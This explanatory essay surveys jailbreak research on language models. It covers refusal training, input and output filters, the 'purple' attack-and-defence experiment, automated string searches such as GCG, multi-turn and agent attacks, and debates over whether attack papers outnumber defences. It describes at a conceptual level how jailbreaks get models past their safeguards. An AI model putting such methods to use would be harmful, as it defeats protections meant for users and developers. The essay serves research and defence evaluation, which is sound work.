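# The Research Value of the Growing Volume of Jailbreak Papers

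## What is a jailbreak paper, and what is it for?

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a bomb. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developers trained or configured it to refuse. The word comes from iPhone owners, who "jailbroke" the phone's operating system to use features Apple had blocked.

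A jailbreak paper presents a way to jailbreak a model and measures how often it works. Researchers have published these papers steadily since 2023, and they now disagree about the value of the newest ones. Javier Rando, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, argued in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) that most of them seek slightly higher scores on weaknesses the field already knows. In replies he published on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, colleagues answered that even incremental work draws people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to breakthroughs. Defenders of the practice add that researchers need attacks to test and improve defences.

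### How refusal works and how it breaks

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and it picks up whatever the text contains, including hazardous knowledge. Developers then train it to refuse by collecting examples of wanted and unwanted responses and adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the wanted kind more likely. Some do this directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Others first train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The hazardous knowledge usually remains in the model, which is why Rando describes refusal as a security feature and a jailbreak as a way around it.

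Developers can also put filters around the model. An input filter screens the user's message before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the response before the user sees it. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists two other places for a defence: the standing instructions that a developer puts in front of every conversation, and the generation process, which software can interrupt when a response starts to become unsafe.

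In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) built a harmless version of the contest between jailbreak attacks and defences. They defined an output as unsafe if it contained the word "purple". They had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that invite the word, and took three small open models whose answers avoided it on only 11 to 15 per cent of the test questions. After training on pairs of answers with and without the word, all three models avoided it every time. For example, when asked what red and blue make, one model answered with a colour "intermediate between the two".

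The researchers next ran an automated search for a string of characters that, when added to a question, would make the trained models say "purple" again. With such strings added, the models avoided the word at most 3.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then added ten of the strings to the training data, and the retrained models avoided the word every time when tested on ten new strings. When the researchers repeated the search against the retrained models, the avoidance rate fell to between 0 and 8.7 per cent, though one of the three models failed only after a change in the test set-up. An input filter that reworded each question was nearly perfect against the old strings but failed once the researchers designed an attack that took the rewording into account.

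Only the output filter held, because a program can check for a single word without error. No existing program can check for "harmful" as reliably. The models were small ones from 2023, and the attackers had full access to their weights, so the percentages are no guide to a current commercial system. But most of the literature follows the same sequence of moves.

Retraining a model to remove its refusals is not a jailbreak in the sense used here, because the attacker changes the model and not the input. Prompt injection, in which instructions planted in a web page or other outside material redirect a system that reads it, overlaps with jailbreaking. Another survey, by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counts an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy, so an injection that merely diverts the system to another permitted task does not qualify.

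### The parts of a jailbreak paper

Most jailbreak papers share a skeleton, which Xu and colleagues set out in symbols. Let *M* be the target model, meaning the model or system on which the researchers test the attack, and let *P* be a harmful request that *M* would normally refuse. The method is a transformation *T* that turns *P* into a new input, *T*(*P*). The model returns a response:

*R* = *M*(*T*(*P*))

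A judge then decides whether the response counts as a success. Formally, the judge is a function that takes *R* and the original request *P* and returns true or false. It does not take *T*(*P*), because the transformation may have altered the request so much that nobody could read its intent.

In the purple experiment the judge is a trivial program. For real harm, the judge may be a rule, a classifier, a language model or a person. Early papers checked the response for fixed phrases. Most later ones use another language model as the judge, although *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such judges still fall short of human judgement.

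The researchers also need a set of harmful requests. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assembled a question set of 107,250 samples under 13 headings from OpenAI's usage policy, including hate speech and malware, and used it to test six models. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests for which the judge counts the attack as a success. Kim and colleagues instead report the share for which the defence holds, so their 3.5 per cent corresponds to an ASR of 96.5 per cent.

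A percentage means little on its own, so papers measure the new attack against one or more existing ones, called comparison attacks, ideally on the same requests and target models. Every attack also has an attempt budget, the number of responses it may draw from the target for each request. A fair comparison has to account for this budget, because an attack with a hundred tries has more chances to succeed than an attack with one.

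An incremental attack paper is one whose main result is a higher success rate for exploiting a known weakness. Rando describes the typical case as a claim that models *Y* are vulnerable to method *X*, and that a variant *X*′ gains another 5 per cent. A systematization paper, or SoK ("systematization of knowledge"), organises and assesses existing research instead of presenting a new method. Xu's and Mia's surveys are both examples. Xu and colleagues also ran experiments with 13 existing attacks, 5 defences and 4 automated judges, and scored the attacks on seven measures because they consider the attack success rate (ASR) too narrow on its own.

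### Four things an attack can provide

An attack can provide proof that a weakness exists, a way to test defences, data for training them, or an explanation of why models fail. A paper may provide one or more of these, and the value of a new paper depends a good deal on which it provides.

A few successful attacks are enough to prove that a weakness exists. Before the purple experiment, it was reasonable to suppose that training would at least enforce a ban on one word. A handful of strings showed that it did not in the three models involved. The first chatbot jailbreaks showed the same for refusal in general. A later attack on the same weakness proves something new only if there was reason to think the weakness was gone, for example because a developer had claimed to fix it.

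Developers continually need to test new defences by running attacks against them. They want to know a system's worst-case robustness, which is its resistance to the strongest available attack rather than to typical or already known ones. As Kim and colleagues note, each test gives only an upper bound on a defence's strength, since some other attack may do better. The most informative test is therefore usually an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. The rewording filter was near-perfect against the old strings, but an attacker who knew about it was able to break it.

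That quantity is hard to measure for language models. Rando and colleagues contrast them with image classifiers, for which researchers could write down a precise objective and let an optimisation procedure find worst-case inputs better than any person could. Text is discrete, the range of possible inputs has no useful limit, and no formula defines "harmful". In 2025 they judged that people working by hand were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs. Testers can therefore never be sure they already have the strongest attack, which is a reason to want more attacks, or at least more of a different kind.

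The ten strings that went back into the purple training data illustrate the use of attacks as training material. Defence utility is the safety gain a defender gets from using an attack's examples to build or train a defence. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, express it through a function *v*(*S*): take a set of attacks *S*, build a defence from their examples, and measure how safe the defended model is on test attacks kept aside for the purpose. The contribution of an attack *a* is the rise in *v* when *a* joins the set:

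*v*(*S* with *a*) − *v*(*S*)

This number depends on what *S* already contains. An attack adds little if *S* already includes one that exposes the same failure, but two modest attacks that expose different failures may together add a lot.

Zhou and colleagues then ranked ten categories of attack by ASR, the usual measure, and by the defence utility of each category used alone. They used the open model Llama-3-8B, with a defence that places example attacks in the model's context and leaves its weights unchanged. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.215, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Optimised strings had the highest ASR but ranked seventh for utility, while role-play ranked second despite an ASR of zero. Ten categories on one model give at best a rough estimate of the correlation, but the role-play result shows that an attack can fail to break a model and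 still be useful for defending it.

Explanation is the most demanding of the four. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed that safety training fails for two reasons. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be both helpful and safe, and an input can set these goals against each other so that helpfulness wins. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it can process some inputs that the safety training does not reach. The purple strings fit this description, because the training questions were all in ordinary English.

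Wei and colleagues used their two causes to design new attacks, which succeeded on every prompt in a set of unsafe requests from the developers' own test sets. This is decent support for their account, though other explanations may also fit. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood and the two-cause account as a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) pursued the second cause, hypothesizing that techniques a model resists individually can succeed in combination. Many attacks come with no such explanation. For example, an automated search can find a string that works without showing why it does.

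### From hand-written prompts to automated search

The success rates in early jailbreak papers apply only to the models tested, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which their developers have since replaced several times.

Ordinary users wrote the first jailbreaks and began trading them on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 of these prompts, posted by 803 user accounts between December 2022 and December 2023. Of those accounts, 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. Five of the prompts reached an attack success rate of 0.95 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. The new finding was that people with no inside access to a model could get past its refusals by writing prompts in ordinary language.

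After a November 2023 update to ChatGPT, about 71 per cent of the prompts in the same collection had an ASR below 0.1. Lightly rewording the most effective ones then raised their ASR from 0.477 to as much as 0.857, so the update had stopped many particular prompts but left the weakness largely in place.

In 2023, researchers automated the search for jailbreaks by using numerical optimisation on open models, whose weights anyone can download, to find strings that suppressed refusal. This showed that jailbreaks did not need a human writer. More surprisingly, the strings often worked on closed commercial models too, including ChatGPT. That same year, other researchers had one language model write and revise jailbreaks against another, which required no access to weights and produced readable text instead of gibberish. By 2024, attacks spread over several turns of conversation had become a separate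 line of research. They showed that an attacker could gradually lead a model to an answer it would have refused at the outset.

Recent work has moved to agents, systems in which a language model plans, keeps a memory and operates other software. Mia and colleagues found in September 2026 that a defence can block an agent's unsafe final response even though its plan, memory or tool use has already gone wrong. They also report that modern models refuse plainly harmful requests much more reliably than the models on which researchers developed most known attacks, but that this does not make them robust to jailbreaks. Their experiments used two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so evidence about the largest commercial systems has to come from other studies.

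AI companies also write about jailbreaks. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, apparently because officials had learned of a jailbreak for one of them, Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which bypasses a model's safeguards to a limited extent, from a universal one, which bypasses them very broadly. According to the company, outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the claim covers only what those testers had found by then. Anthropic also wrote that it suspects no model can currently resist jailbreaks perfectly.

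## How many attack papers are there, and why do researchers write them?

There is no reliable yearly count of jailbreak papers. Conferences tend to publish totals for all topics together. ICLR (2026), a large machine-learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting and accepted 5,355. Studies that sort papers by topic mostly use categories broader than jailbreaks, such as language model security.

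*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct count. The researchers, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, took 932 papers from a database kept by Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for language models. They used a language model to list the attacks each paper discusses, and found that 863 papers discuss at least one attack on a model in use rather than in training. Of these, 45 are from 2023, 194 from 2024, 365 from 2025, and 259 from 2026 as of 10 April, when the researchers consulted the database. Jailbreaks come up in 712 of the papers, but some of those only discuss or test an existing attack rather than introduce a new one.

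Promptfoo does not publish its criteria for including a paper, and its coverage appears to be low. Iyer and colleagues looked up the 26 relevant attack papers cited in an independent survey and found eight of them in the database. That sample is too small to correct the totals, since the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth to a half. Without the criteria, the trend is also hard to interpret. The database lists 183 papers from the first half of 2025, 182 from the second half, and 259 from the first hundred days of 2026. Researchers may have written far more papers, or Promptfoo may have collected them more thoroughly.

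Broader studies also show that the literature is growing fast. *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Singh and Gupta, 2026) searched Scopus and Web of Science, two indexes of academic publications, and found 410 papers, with average growth of 114 per cent a year. The search terms also covered data leakage and other privacy problems, and the results were not screened by hand. The two indexes leave out work that exists only as a preprint. That may be a large omission, since 37 of the 50 papers in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, were still preprints.

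*LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identified 14,648 papers that discuss the limitations of language models among almost 250,000 dated between January 2022 and March 2025. On the preprint server arXiv, such papers increased more than 28-fold, and security risks were among the topics that became more prominent. Over the same period, language-model papers overall grew nearly eightfold as a share of the arXiv papers collected, so part of the rise in jailbreak papers comes from the growth of language-model research.

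Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling have also grown as a share of AI safety research, from 18 per cent of papers in 2020 to 60 per cent in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026). That grouping doesn't count attacks and defences separately. Together, these studies are good evidence that attack research has grown quickly, but they don't show how many jailbreak papers appear each year or how many of those are incremental.

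### Do attack papers outnumber defence papers?

Critics of the current literature often add that attacks crowd out defences. Mia and colleagues, who surveyed jailbreaks of both chatbots and agents, found 271 candidate attacks and 88 candidate defences in a search last updated in August 2026. After they removed duplicates and work outside their scope, 116 attacks and 63 defences remained. This screening alone lowered the ratio of attacks to defences from 3.1 to 1.8.

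Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, tried to measure the imbalance between attack and defence papers across AI security. Zhang classified the works cited by 16 systematization papers (SoKs), nearly all from leading security conferences. A work counted as an attack paper if its main contribution was to find, demonstrate or improve a way of exploiting a weakness, and as a defence paper if its main contribution was to prevent, detect or limit such exploitation. After removing duplicates and excluding surveys, benchmarks, data sets and papers that leaned neither way, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper.

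The ratio of attack to defence papers varies widely by venue. Security venues published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defence papers, and all four leading security conferences published more attacks than defences, at ratios between 1.95:1 and 3.5:1. AI venues were closer to even, with 332 attacks and 297 defences. Among them, the main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) published slightly more defences, while computer-vision conferences published far more attacks. Zhang attributes the computer-vision figure to the field's long tradition of research on fooling image classifiers.

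Jailbreak research may be closer to the machine-learning pattern than to the security one. In Singh and Gupta's collection, 24 papers came from the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and ten each came from NeurIPS and AAAI, both general AI conferences. None of the four leading security conferences was among the eight largest sources.

The overall ratio of 1.24 depends heavily on which subjects researchers happened to review. Zhang's appendix gives the counts for each SoK before duplicates were removed. These total 787 attacks and 563 defences, a ratio of about 1.40. One SoK on black-box attacks, which need no access to a model's internals, accounts for 172 of the attacks and only five of the defences. Without it, the ratio drops to about 1.10. Another SoK, on certified robustness, meaning mathematical proof that small changes to an input cannot alter a model's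 output, accounts for 162 of the defences and 19 of the attacks. Leaving out that SoK instead raises the ratio to about 1.92. Attacks outnumber defences in all of these totals, and in 12 of the 16 individual SoKs (the paper's text gives 11).

To broaden the sample, Zhang counted the attack and defence papers in more surveys and reported a mean attack-to-defence ratio of 2.15. Zhang gives the number of surveys as 21 in the text but lists 24 in the appendix. The mean covers the 15 for which Zhang calculated a ratio. The appendix has both counts for one other survey, on machine unlearning (methods for making a model forget part of its training data), with 14 attacks and 68 defences. Including it lowers the mean to about 2.03.

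Averaging ratios has a more basic problem. Suppose one survey cites 40 attacks and 10 defences, and another cites 10 attacks and 40 defences. Together they cite 50 of each, but their ratios of attacks to defences are 4 and 0.25, which average just over 2.1. If we instead add up the papers in the 16 surveys, we get 641 attacks and 442 defences, or about 1.45 to 1. Attacks still lead, but by much less than the average ratio of 2.15 suggests.

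Six of the reviews with usable counts concern language models. One of them is about membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular text was in a model's training data, and it cites 5.4 attacks for every defence. The other five deal with jailbreaks or with safeguards against misuse:

| Subject of the review | Year | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attacks per defence |
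|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails against jailbreaks | 2025 | 35 | 58 | 0.6 |
| Prompt-based jailbreaks of leading chatbots | 2026 | 25 | 31 | 0.8 |
| Jailbreak attacks and defences | 2024 | 53 | 30 | 1.8 |
| Safeguards for language models | 2025 | 37 | 17 | 2.2 |
| Jailbreak attacks, defences and evaluation | 2026 | 41 | 8 | 5.1 |

Two surveys of jailbreaking from 2026 thus give opposite results. Reviews outside Zhang's sample vary almost as much. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) has 64 papers on attacks and 18 on defences, while *Clawed and Dangerous* has 11 and 12. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers robots and other physical machines controlled by AI models, has 58 attack records and 61 defence records. In that area, defences outnumbered attacks each year from 2023 to 2025, but attacks outnumbered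 defences by 30 to 23 in 2026, when the count stopped in mid-August.

All these ratios describe what reviews cite, which is a poor guide to what researchers produced. A review's subject determines much of the balance, since a review of guardrails will cite many guardrails. Reviews also cite the papers that shaped a debate and omit those that nobody took up, so researchers could publish many more minor attack papers without changing the ratio. Inclusion rules matter too. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* required at least 20 citations for most preprints from before 2025 and set no minimum for later ones.

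Reviews also lag behind the research. In the SoK data, attack papers begin to outnumber defence papers around 2016, and the gap is widest in 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. The numbers of both fall after 2022, which Zhang attributes to the time it takes to write and publish a review. The data therefore cover very little of the period when people have been writing jailbreak papers. Zhang acknowledges that the counts reflect how reviews present the field and do not directly measure its output. He recommends repeating the count on a larger, independent collection.

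### Why attacks are easier to publish

Zhang's account of the incentives starts with novelty and does not depend on the exact size of the imbalance. An attack can count as new because it uses a new technique, applies an old one to a new target, or exposes a failure under conditions that nobody had tested. Each new model or product gives researchers another target. Zhang cites the SoK on membership inference, which describes a surge of attack papers after the release of the GPT models and finds weak evaluation in many of them. To make a comparable contribution, a defence usually has to keep working against attackers who adapt to it.

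The two kinds of paper also make logically different claims. With *M* again standing for the target model, an attack paper needs to establish only that:

there is an attack *a* that succeeds against *M*.

Readers expect a defence paper to establish something close to this:

for every attack *a*, *a* fails against *M* once the defence is in place.

One successful example proves the attack claim and refutes the defence claim. No number of failed attacks can prove the defence claim, so the tests in the "purple" experiment gave only upper bounds.

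A defence that stops most kinds of attack can still fail against an attacker who tries them all. Suppose there are 20 kinds of attack, and a defence has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so an attacker who tries everything has about a 64 per cent chance of getting through. Real attacks are not independent, since a defence that stops one will often stop similar ones, so the true odds are usually better for the defender. But an attacker who can choose among methods still has an advantage that grows with the number of methods.

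The easier standard is appropriate for showing that a weakness exists. It is less appropriate for an incremental attack paper, which makes a comparative claim that a handful of successes cannot establish.

Reviewers often seem to judge attack papers leniently. Zhang cites a systematization of knowledge (SoK) paper on black-box attacks that found selectively chosen threat models (assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do) and a failure to test against strong enough opponents. Another example comes from federated learning, in which participants train a shared model by exchanging updates instead of raw data. Some attacks reconstruct the private data from those updates, but they often work best when each update comes from a single training example. Defenders have to show that their method works in broader and more realistic conditions. They may also have to show that it does no harm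 elsewhere, since a defence against one risk can make another worse.

*The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)*, an opinion post on a personal blog, says that peer reviewers hold defences to a higher standard than attacks. Researchers who submit a defence that stops 95 per cent of attacks have to answer for the other 5 per cent, for an attack that appeared two weeks ago and for other types of model, while nobody expects an attack paper to break every model. The blogger has spoken to several researchers who left defence work for this reason, and contrasts a year spent building a defence with three months spent finding an attack. This evidence is anecdotal, and the time spans look more like illustrations than measurements. The blogger thinks reviewers should demand rigorous testing but should not expect a defence to solve the whole problem.

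Attack papers also have a clearer story: the researchers show that a system people trust rests on a false assumption. Researchers who propose a defence can say only that it withstood the attacks they tried, under the conditions they chose, and the next paper may overturn the result. Zhang adds that the prestige of an attack tends to last longer. Readers may value it as a discovery about how a system behaves even after the exploit has stopped working, whereas they tend to see a defence as a temporary repair.

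Early papers on a weakness may also earn more citations. The most cited paper in Singh and Gupta's collection, in which Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks in 2023, has 313 citations. Another 2023 paper is second with 187, and the average for the whole collection is about four. The comparison is not quite fair because older papers have had more time to be cited, but the difference gives researchers a reason to publish quickly when a new kind of target appears.

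Attacks also take fewer resources than defences. Zhang gives the example of attacks that reconstruct a neural network from physical signals such as a chip's power use. Researchers can carry these out in a laboratory with fairly accessible equipment, while an effective defence may require redesigning the hardware. There is a similar gap for jailbreaks, because anyone with an account can attack a commercial chatbot, but only the company that runs it can retrain the model or change its filters. Academics can still build and test defences on open models, but without knowing whether the results carry over to the commercial one.

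Finally, some defence work never becomes public. Companies have good reasons to protect their models but few to explain in detail how they do it. Zhang cites a SoK on model extraction, the theft of a model by copying its behaviour or its files, whose authors knew of no industry defences against several of the threats they studied. Such defences may still exist unpublished. If so, the literature understates how much defence work goes on, and a shortage of defence papers is weaker evidence of a shortage of defence work.

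These explanations are plausible, but Zhang supports them with remarks from existing reviews and has no data on why researchers choose their topics. A more direct test would compare acceptance rates for attack and defence submissions of similar quality, which the paper does not do. Its venue figures also suggest that defences are not harder to publish everywhere, since NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR do not lean towards attacks. Zhang suggests that research communities differ in their norms and in how they evaluate papers. If so, the incentive to write attack papers is more a feature of some communities than of AI security as a whole. An attack paper can also be quick to write and easy to publish and still expose something that defenders need to know.

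### Is the imbalance a problem?

Zhang proposes that the field should reward defence work more than it does now, but does not call for fewer attack papers or for equal numbers of attack and defence papers. Zhang also considers two alternative views.

One view is that the present balance between attack and defence papers is right. Researchers have to understand how a system fails before they can protect it, and defences developed too early may be weak or misleading. Attack research can also calm exaggerated fears. For example, a SoK on federated learning found that some attacks were less dangerous than earlier papers had suggested. Zhang accepts this view for young areas but argues that others have matured. Researchers have spent years cataloguing attacks on image classifiers, membership inference and model extraction, and a stronger defence in those areas may now be worth more than another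 attack. Zhang also argues that the surplus of attack papers is not a passing phase of exploration, because the gap widened as the field grew.

The point about maturity is persuasive, but the one about the widening gap is much less so, because it relies on the same citation data, which cannot measure output and largely predate jailbreaks. The case for further exploration of jailbreaks therefore depends largely on whether the area is mature. The basic weakness of chatbots has been public knowledge since 2023, which favours Zhang's position. Agents are newer targets, so the case for exploring them further is stronger.

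The other view is that the field lacks deployed defences, and that more defence papers would not supply them. Many published defences go unused because they slow a system down, lower the quality of its answers or cost too much to install. On this view, the money and effort should go into engineering and maintenance. Zhang concedes that this may be correct in some areas and widens the proposal to include deployment work, benchmark maintenance and better ways for companies to share what they have learned. But Zhang maintains that private engineering cannot replace public research, because outsiders can neither check it nor build on it. Zhang leaves open which changes to the incentives would work.

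## Why do critics say most new jailbreak papers teach little?

Unlike Zhang, Rando calls for fewer attack papers. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, he advises researchers to avoid working on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. He values the first jailbreaks and the automated methods that followed, but he criticizes the papers that came after those.

His argument has three premises:

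1. A jailbreak is a tool for evaluating a model's safeguards.
2. A new evaluation tool is valuable only if it reveals a failure that existing tools miss.
3. Most new jailbreak papers only raise success rates on failures that researchers already know about.

Most new jailbreak papers therefore have little value. Rando states the claims about evaluation and about recent papers outright. The claim about new tools is implicit in his advice that researchers ask, before they start, whether the project will find a new vulnerability that helps people understand how model security fails, or only a better attack on an old one. He calls the better attack "not very interesting academically".

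Rando compares the current literature to ImageNet, a yearly contest to lower the error rate of programs that sort photographs into categories. A team could move up the rankings by improving a fraction of a percentage point without explaining anything about how such programs work, and Rando thinks researchers now chase attack success rates in the same way. Jailbreak results are, if anything, less informative than ImageNet scores, because ImageNet entrants all used the same pictures and scoring rule, whereas jailbreak researchers often choose their own target models, requests and judges. But competing on a single score can lead to a breakthrough. In 2012 a neural network won ImageNet by a wide margin and changed how people did computer vision.

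Rando's most concrete evidence is that the field still tests robustness with the original GCG attack and ignores its slightly improved successors. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is a 2023 method that automatically searches for strings that suppress refusals. Iyer and colleagues found it mentioned in 376 of the 932 papers in their set, more than any other attack, and under 29 names. Another automated method from 2023 is mentioned in 259. Some of the papers may mention GCG only as background, but the counts fit Rando's remark.

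The remark may not show that the successors are useless. Researchers may keep using GCG because they need a common attack for comparison, or because it is already installed. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which presents a system for turning published attacks into runnable code, notes that adding a new attack to a benchmark often takes manual work that someone has to redo for each paper. Continuing to rely on GCG may also be a mistake, since a defence that stops a three-year-old attack could still fail against a newer one.

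The jailbreaks people use when they need strong attacks are more telling. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, the UK and US government AI safety institutes, and academic papers. Most came from experienced red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, and the academic methods cited date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers did not rely on newer academic variants, though this is only one study and they may have had practical reasons for their selection.

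### When a stronger attack changes the verdict

The premise about new tools is the weakest of the three as worded above. Suppose an existing attack succeeds on 60 per cent of requests against an undefended model and on 3 per cent with a defence in place. One new variant scores 65 and 3 per cent, and another scores 60 and 40 per cent. Both exploit a known weakness, but only the second should change anyone's opinion of the defence.

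Something like this happened in the "purple" experiment, when the researchers repeated their search and broke the retrained models. They found no new type of vulnerability, but the result reversed the conclusion about whether the retraining had worked.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies from 2024 in which simple changes to existing attacks broke defences that had looked robust. One re-examined Circuit Breakers, a defence that acts on a model's internal representations. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

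So a new attack can be valuable either by revealing an unknown failure or by overturning a reasonable belief about a defence. Rando accepts this in practice, since his criteria for a good paper include breaking a system that someone claims is robust, such as Circuit Breakers. He rules out the game of whack-a-mole, in which a developer blocks one attack and a researcher shows that a small change gets around the block. That result only confirms what everyone already knew, that the patch had left the underlying weakness in place. The size of an improvement in ASR does not show which of these kinds of result a paper has produced.

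A small improvement can also hide a useful result. Say an old attack succeeds on 50 of 100 requests and a new one on 55. If the 55 include all of the original 50, the two attacks together succeed on 55. If they share only ten, the two together succeed on 95, and a defender who tests with the old attack alone would miss 45 of them. A paper that reports only the success rate would show a five-point gain in both cases. Researchers who think their variant succeeds on many new requests would need to report which ones.

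### How many new papers are incremental?

The claim that most new papers only improve on known attacks is Rando's reading of the field. The abstract of *Do not write that jailbreak paper* describes the post as a survey of the jailbreak literature, but Rando does not report how many papers he read, how he chose them or how he sorted them. He knows the area well and may be right, but a count of such papers would be better evidence.

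Iyer and colleagues come closest to a count, because they also recorded whether each attack on their list was new. They merged different names for the same attack, which reduced the 6,366 mentions to 2,521 distinct attacks. They put the novelty rate at 26.9 per cent in the second half of 2023 and about 18 per cent since, which they interpret to mean that roughly a fifth of newly reported attacks add something to their taxonomy. At first sight this strongly supports Rando, because it seems to leave four fifths that add nothing.

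However, the rate is a share of mentions. For jailbreaks, Iyer and colleagues divide 628 new attacks by 2,869 mentions to get 21.9 per cent. If every paper in a literature introduced one wholly original attack and compared it with five old ones, the novelty rate would be one in six, or about 17 per cent, even though no paper was incremental. Dividing by the 1,350 distinct jailbreaks instead gives a rate of about 47 per cent.

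Neither figure measures the share of papers that are incremental, because an attack can count as new and still be a minor variant of an older one. Iyer and colleagues call their total of 1,133 new attacks an upper bound, since they cannot detect a false claim of novelty unless another paper contradicts it. But their method tended to miss lesser-known attacks, which probably include many new ones.

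The choice of denominator also affects their finding that research on methods for generating attacks has moved from discovery to refinement. The novelty rate for those methods is 11.0 per cent, the lowest of the six categories. But this category includes GCG and other popular comparison attacks, and each further mention of them lowers the rate. Of the category's 492 distinct methods, 270 are new, or about 55 per cent, which is level with the highest of the six.

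The taxonomy itself gives Rando better support. Its 1,350 distinct jailbreaks fall under 316 types, an average of more than four per type. Sixty types contain at least ten techniques each, and the largest, on altered images, contains 126. Many attacks therefore resemble one another, though the researchers recommend splitting the largest types, and a finer taxonomy would show more variety.

The same data show some movement towards new problems. Attacks meant to bypass safety training fell from 92 per cent of distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 74 per cent in the first half of 2026, while attacks that hijack a system or its tools rose from 5 to 16 per cent. Rando encourages work on new kinds of system, so he would welcome at least part of the growth in attack papers.

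Any count of new failures depends on what makes two failures the same. Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two general causes, and if those are the known failures, almost every later jailbreak repeats one of them. Every jailbreak is new if each wording counts as a separate failure. Rando takes a middle position, treating all fictional scenarios as one known weakness and all encodings of a request as another. That seems sensible, but another reader could group jailbreaks differently and get a different count.

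The claim that most new jailbreak papers are incremental is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. *Jailbreak Foundry* describes new attacks as often "lightweight" variants of prompts or programs, which supports Rando's view but is also an informed opinion. A convincing test would have several people independently classify a random sample of papers, using a fixed definition of a known weakness, and report how often they agreed.

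### Objections that Rando answers

In the ICLR Blogposts version of his post, Rando responds to three objections from colleagues. One is that people are bad at judging the impact of their own work. Researchers are likely to think their jailbreak paper is the one worth writing, so reviewers should also have a say. Rando agrees, but he thinks posts like his encourage reflection, and he recommends discussing a project with outside colleagues while it is still an idea.

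This objection is more serious than his reply suggests. His rule exempts people with a very good reason, and if researchers are as biased as he concedes, most will decide they have one. That makes the rule less effective at changing behaviour, but it does not affect his view of the papers themselves.

Rando also largely agrees with the objection that incremental work draws people into the field and builds knowledge. He would just prefer that people work, where they can, on problems where their effort adds more to what would have happened anyway. So the disagreement is about what a researcher would otherwise do. A student who could take on a harder problem loses something by writing up a variant, but one who would otherwise leave the field may not. Neither Rando nor his critics offer data on what people do after a first jailbreak paper.

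Colleagues also told Rando that systems may be improving, and he accepts that they have become more robust in practice. He thinks this is mostly because companies now run closed systems with many components, which are harder to attack from outside. The added difficulty protects users, he says, but worst-case robustness remains unsolved and every system has been broken in some way. Closed systems are also harder to evaluate, so outsiders find it harder to tell whether anyone understands the problem better than before.

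Even if the improvement is real, it does not justify incremental papers unless someone can show that the papers helped cause it.

### Why jailbreaks are hard to study

Rando's post is about how researchers choose their projects. With Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, he has also argued that language models are a difficult subject for this kind of research. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revises a position paper they first released in 2025. It argues that the problems in adversarial machine learning, the study of models under deliberate attack, have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

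It helps to begin with the older problem of fooling an image classifier, which Schwinn and colleagues express in a formula. Let *f* be the model and *x* a photograph. Let *C*(*x*) be the set of altered photographs that the attacker may use, for example those in which no pixel's brightness changes by more than 8 steps out of 255. Let *d* measure how far the model's output moves. The worst case is then:

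δ\*(*x*) = the maximum of *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x̃*)) over all *x̃* in *C*(*x*)

Computing the worst case exactly is usually infeasible, but researchers can set lower and upper bounds on it. An attack that moves the output by some amount proves that the worst case is at least that bad, and a mathematical certificate can prove that it is no worse than some other amount. A stronger attack raises the lower bound even if it uses a familiar technique.

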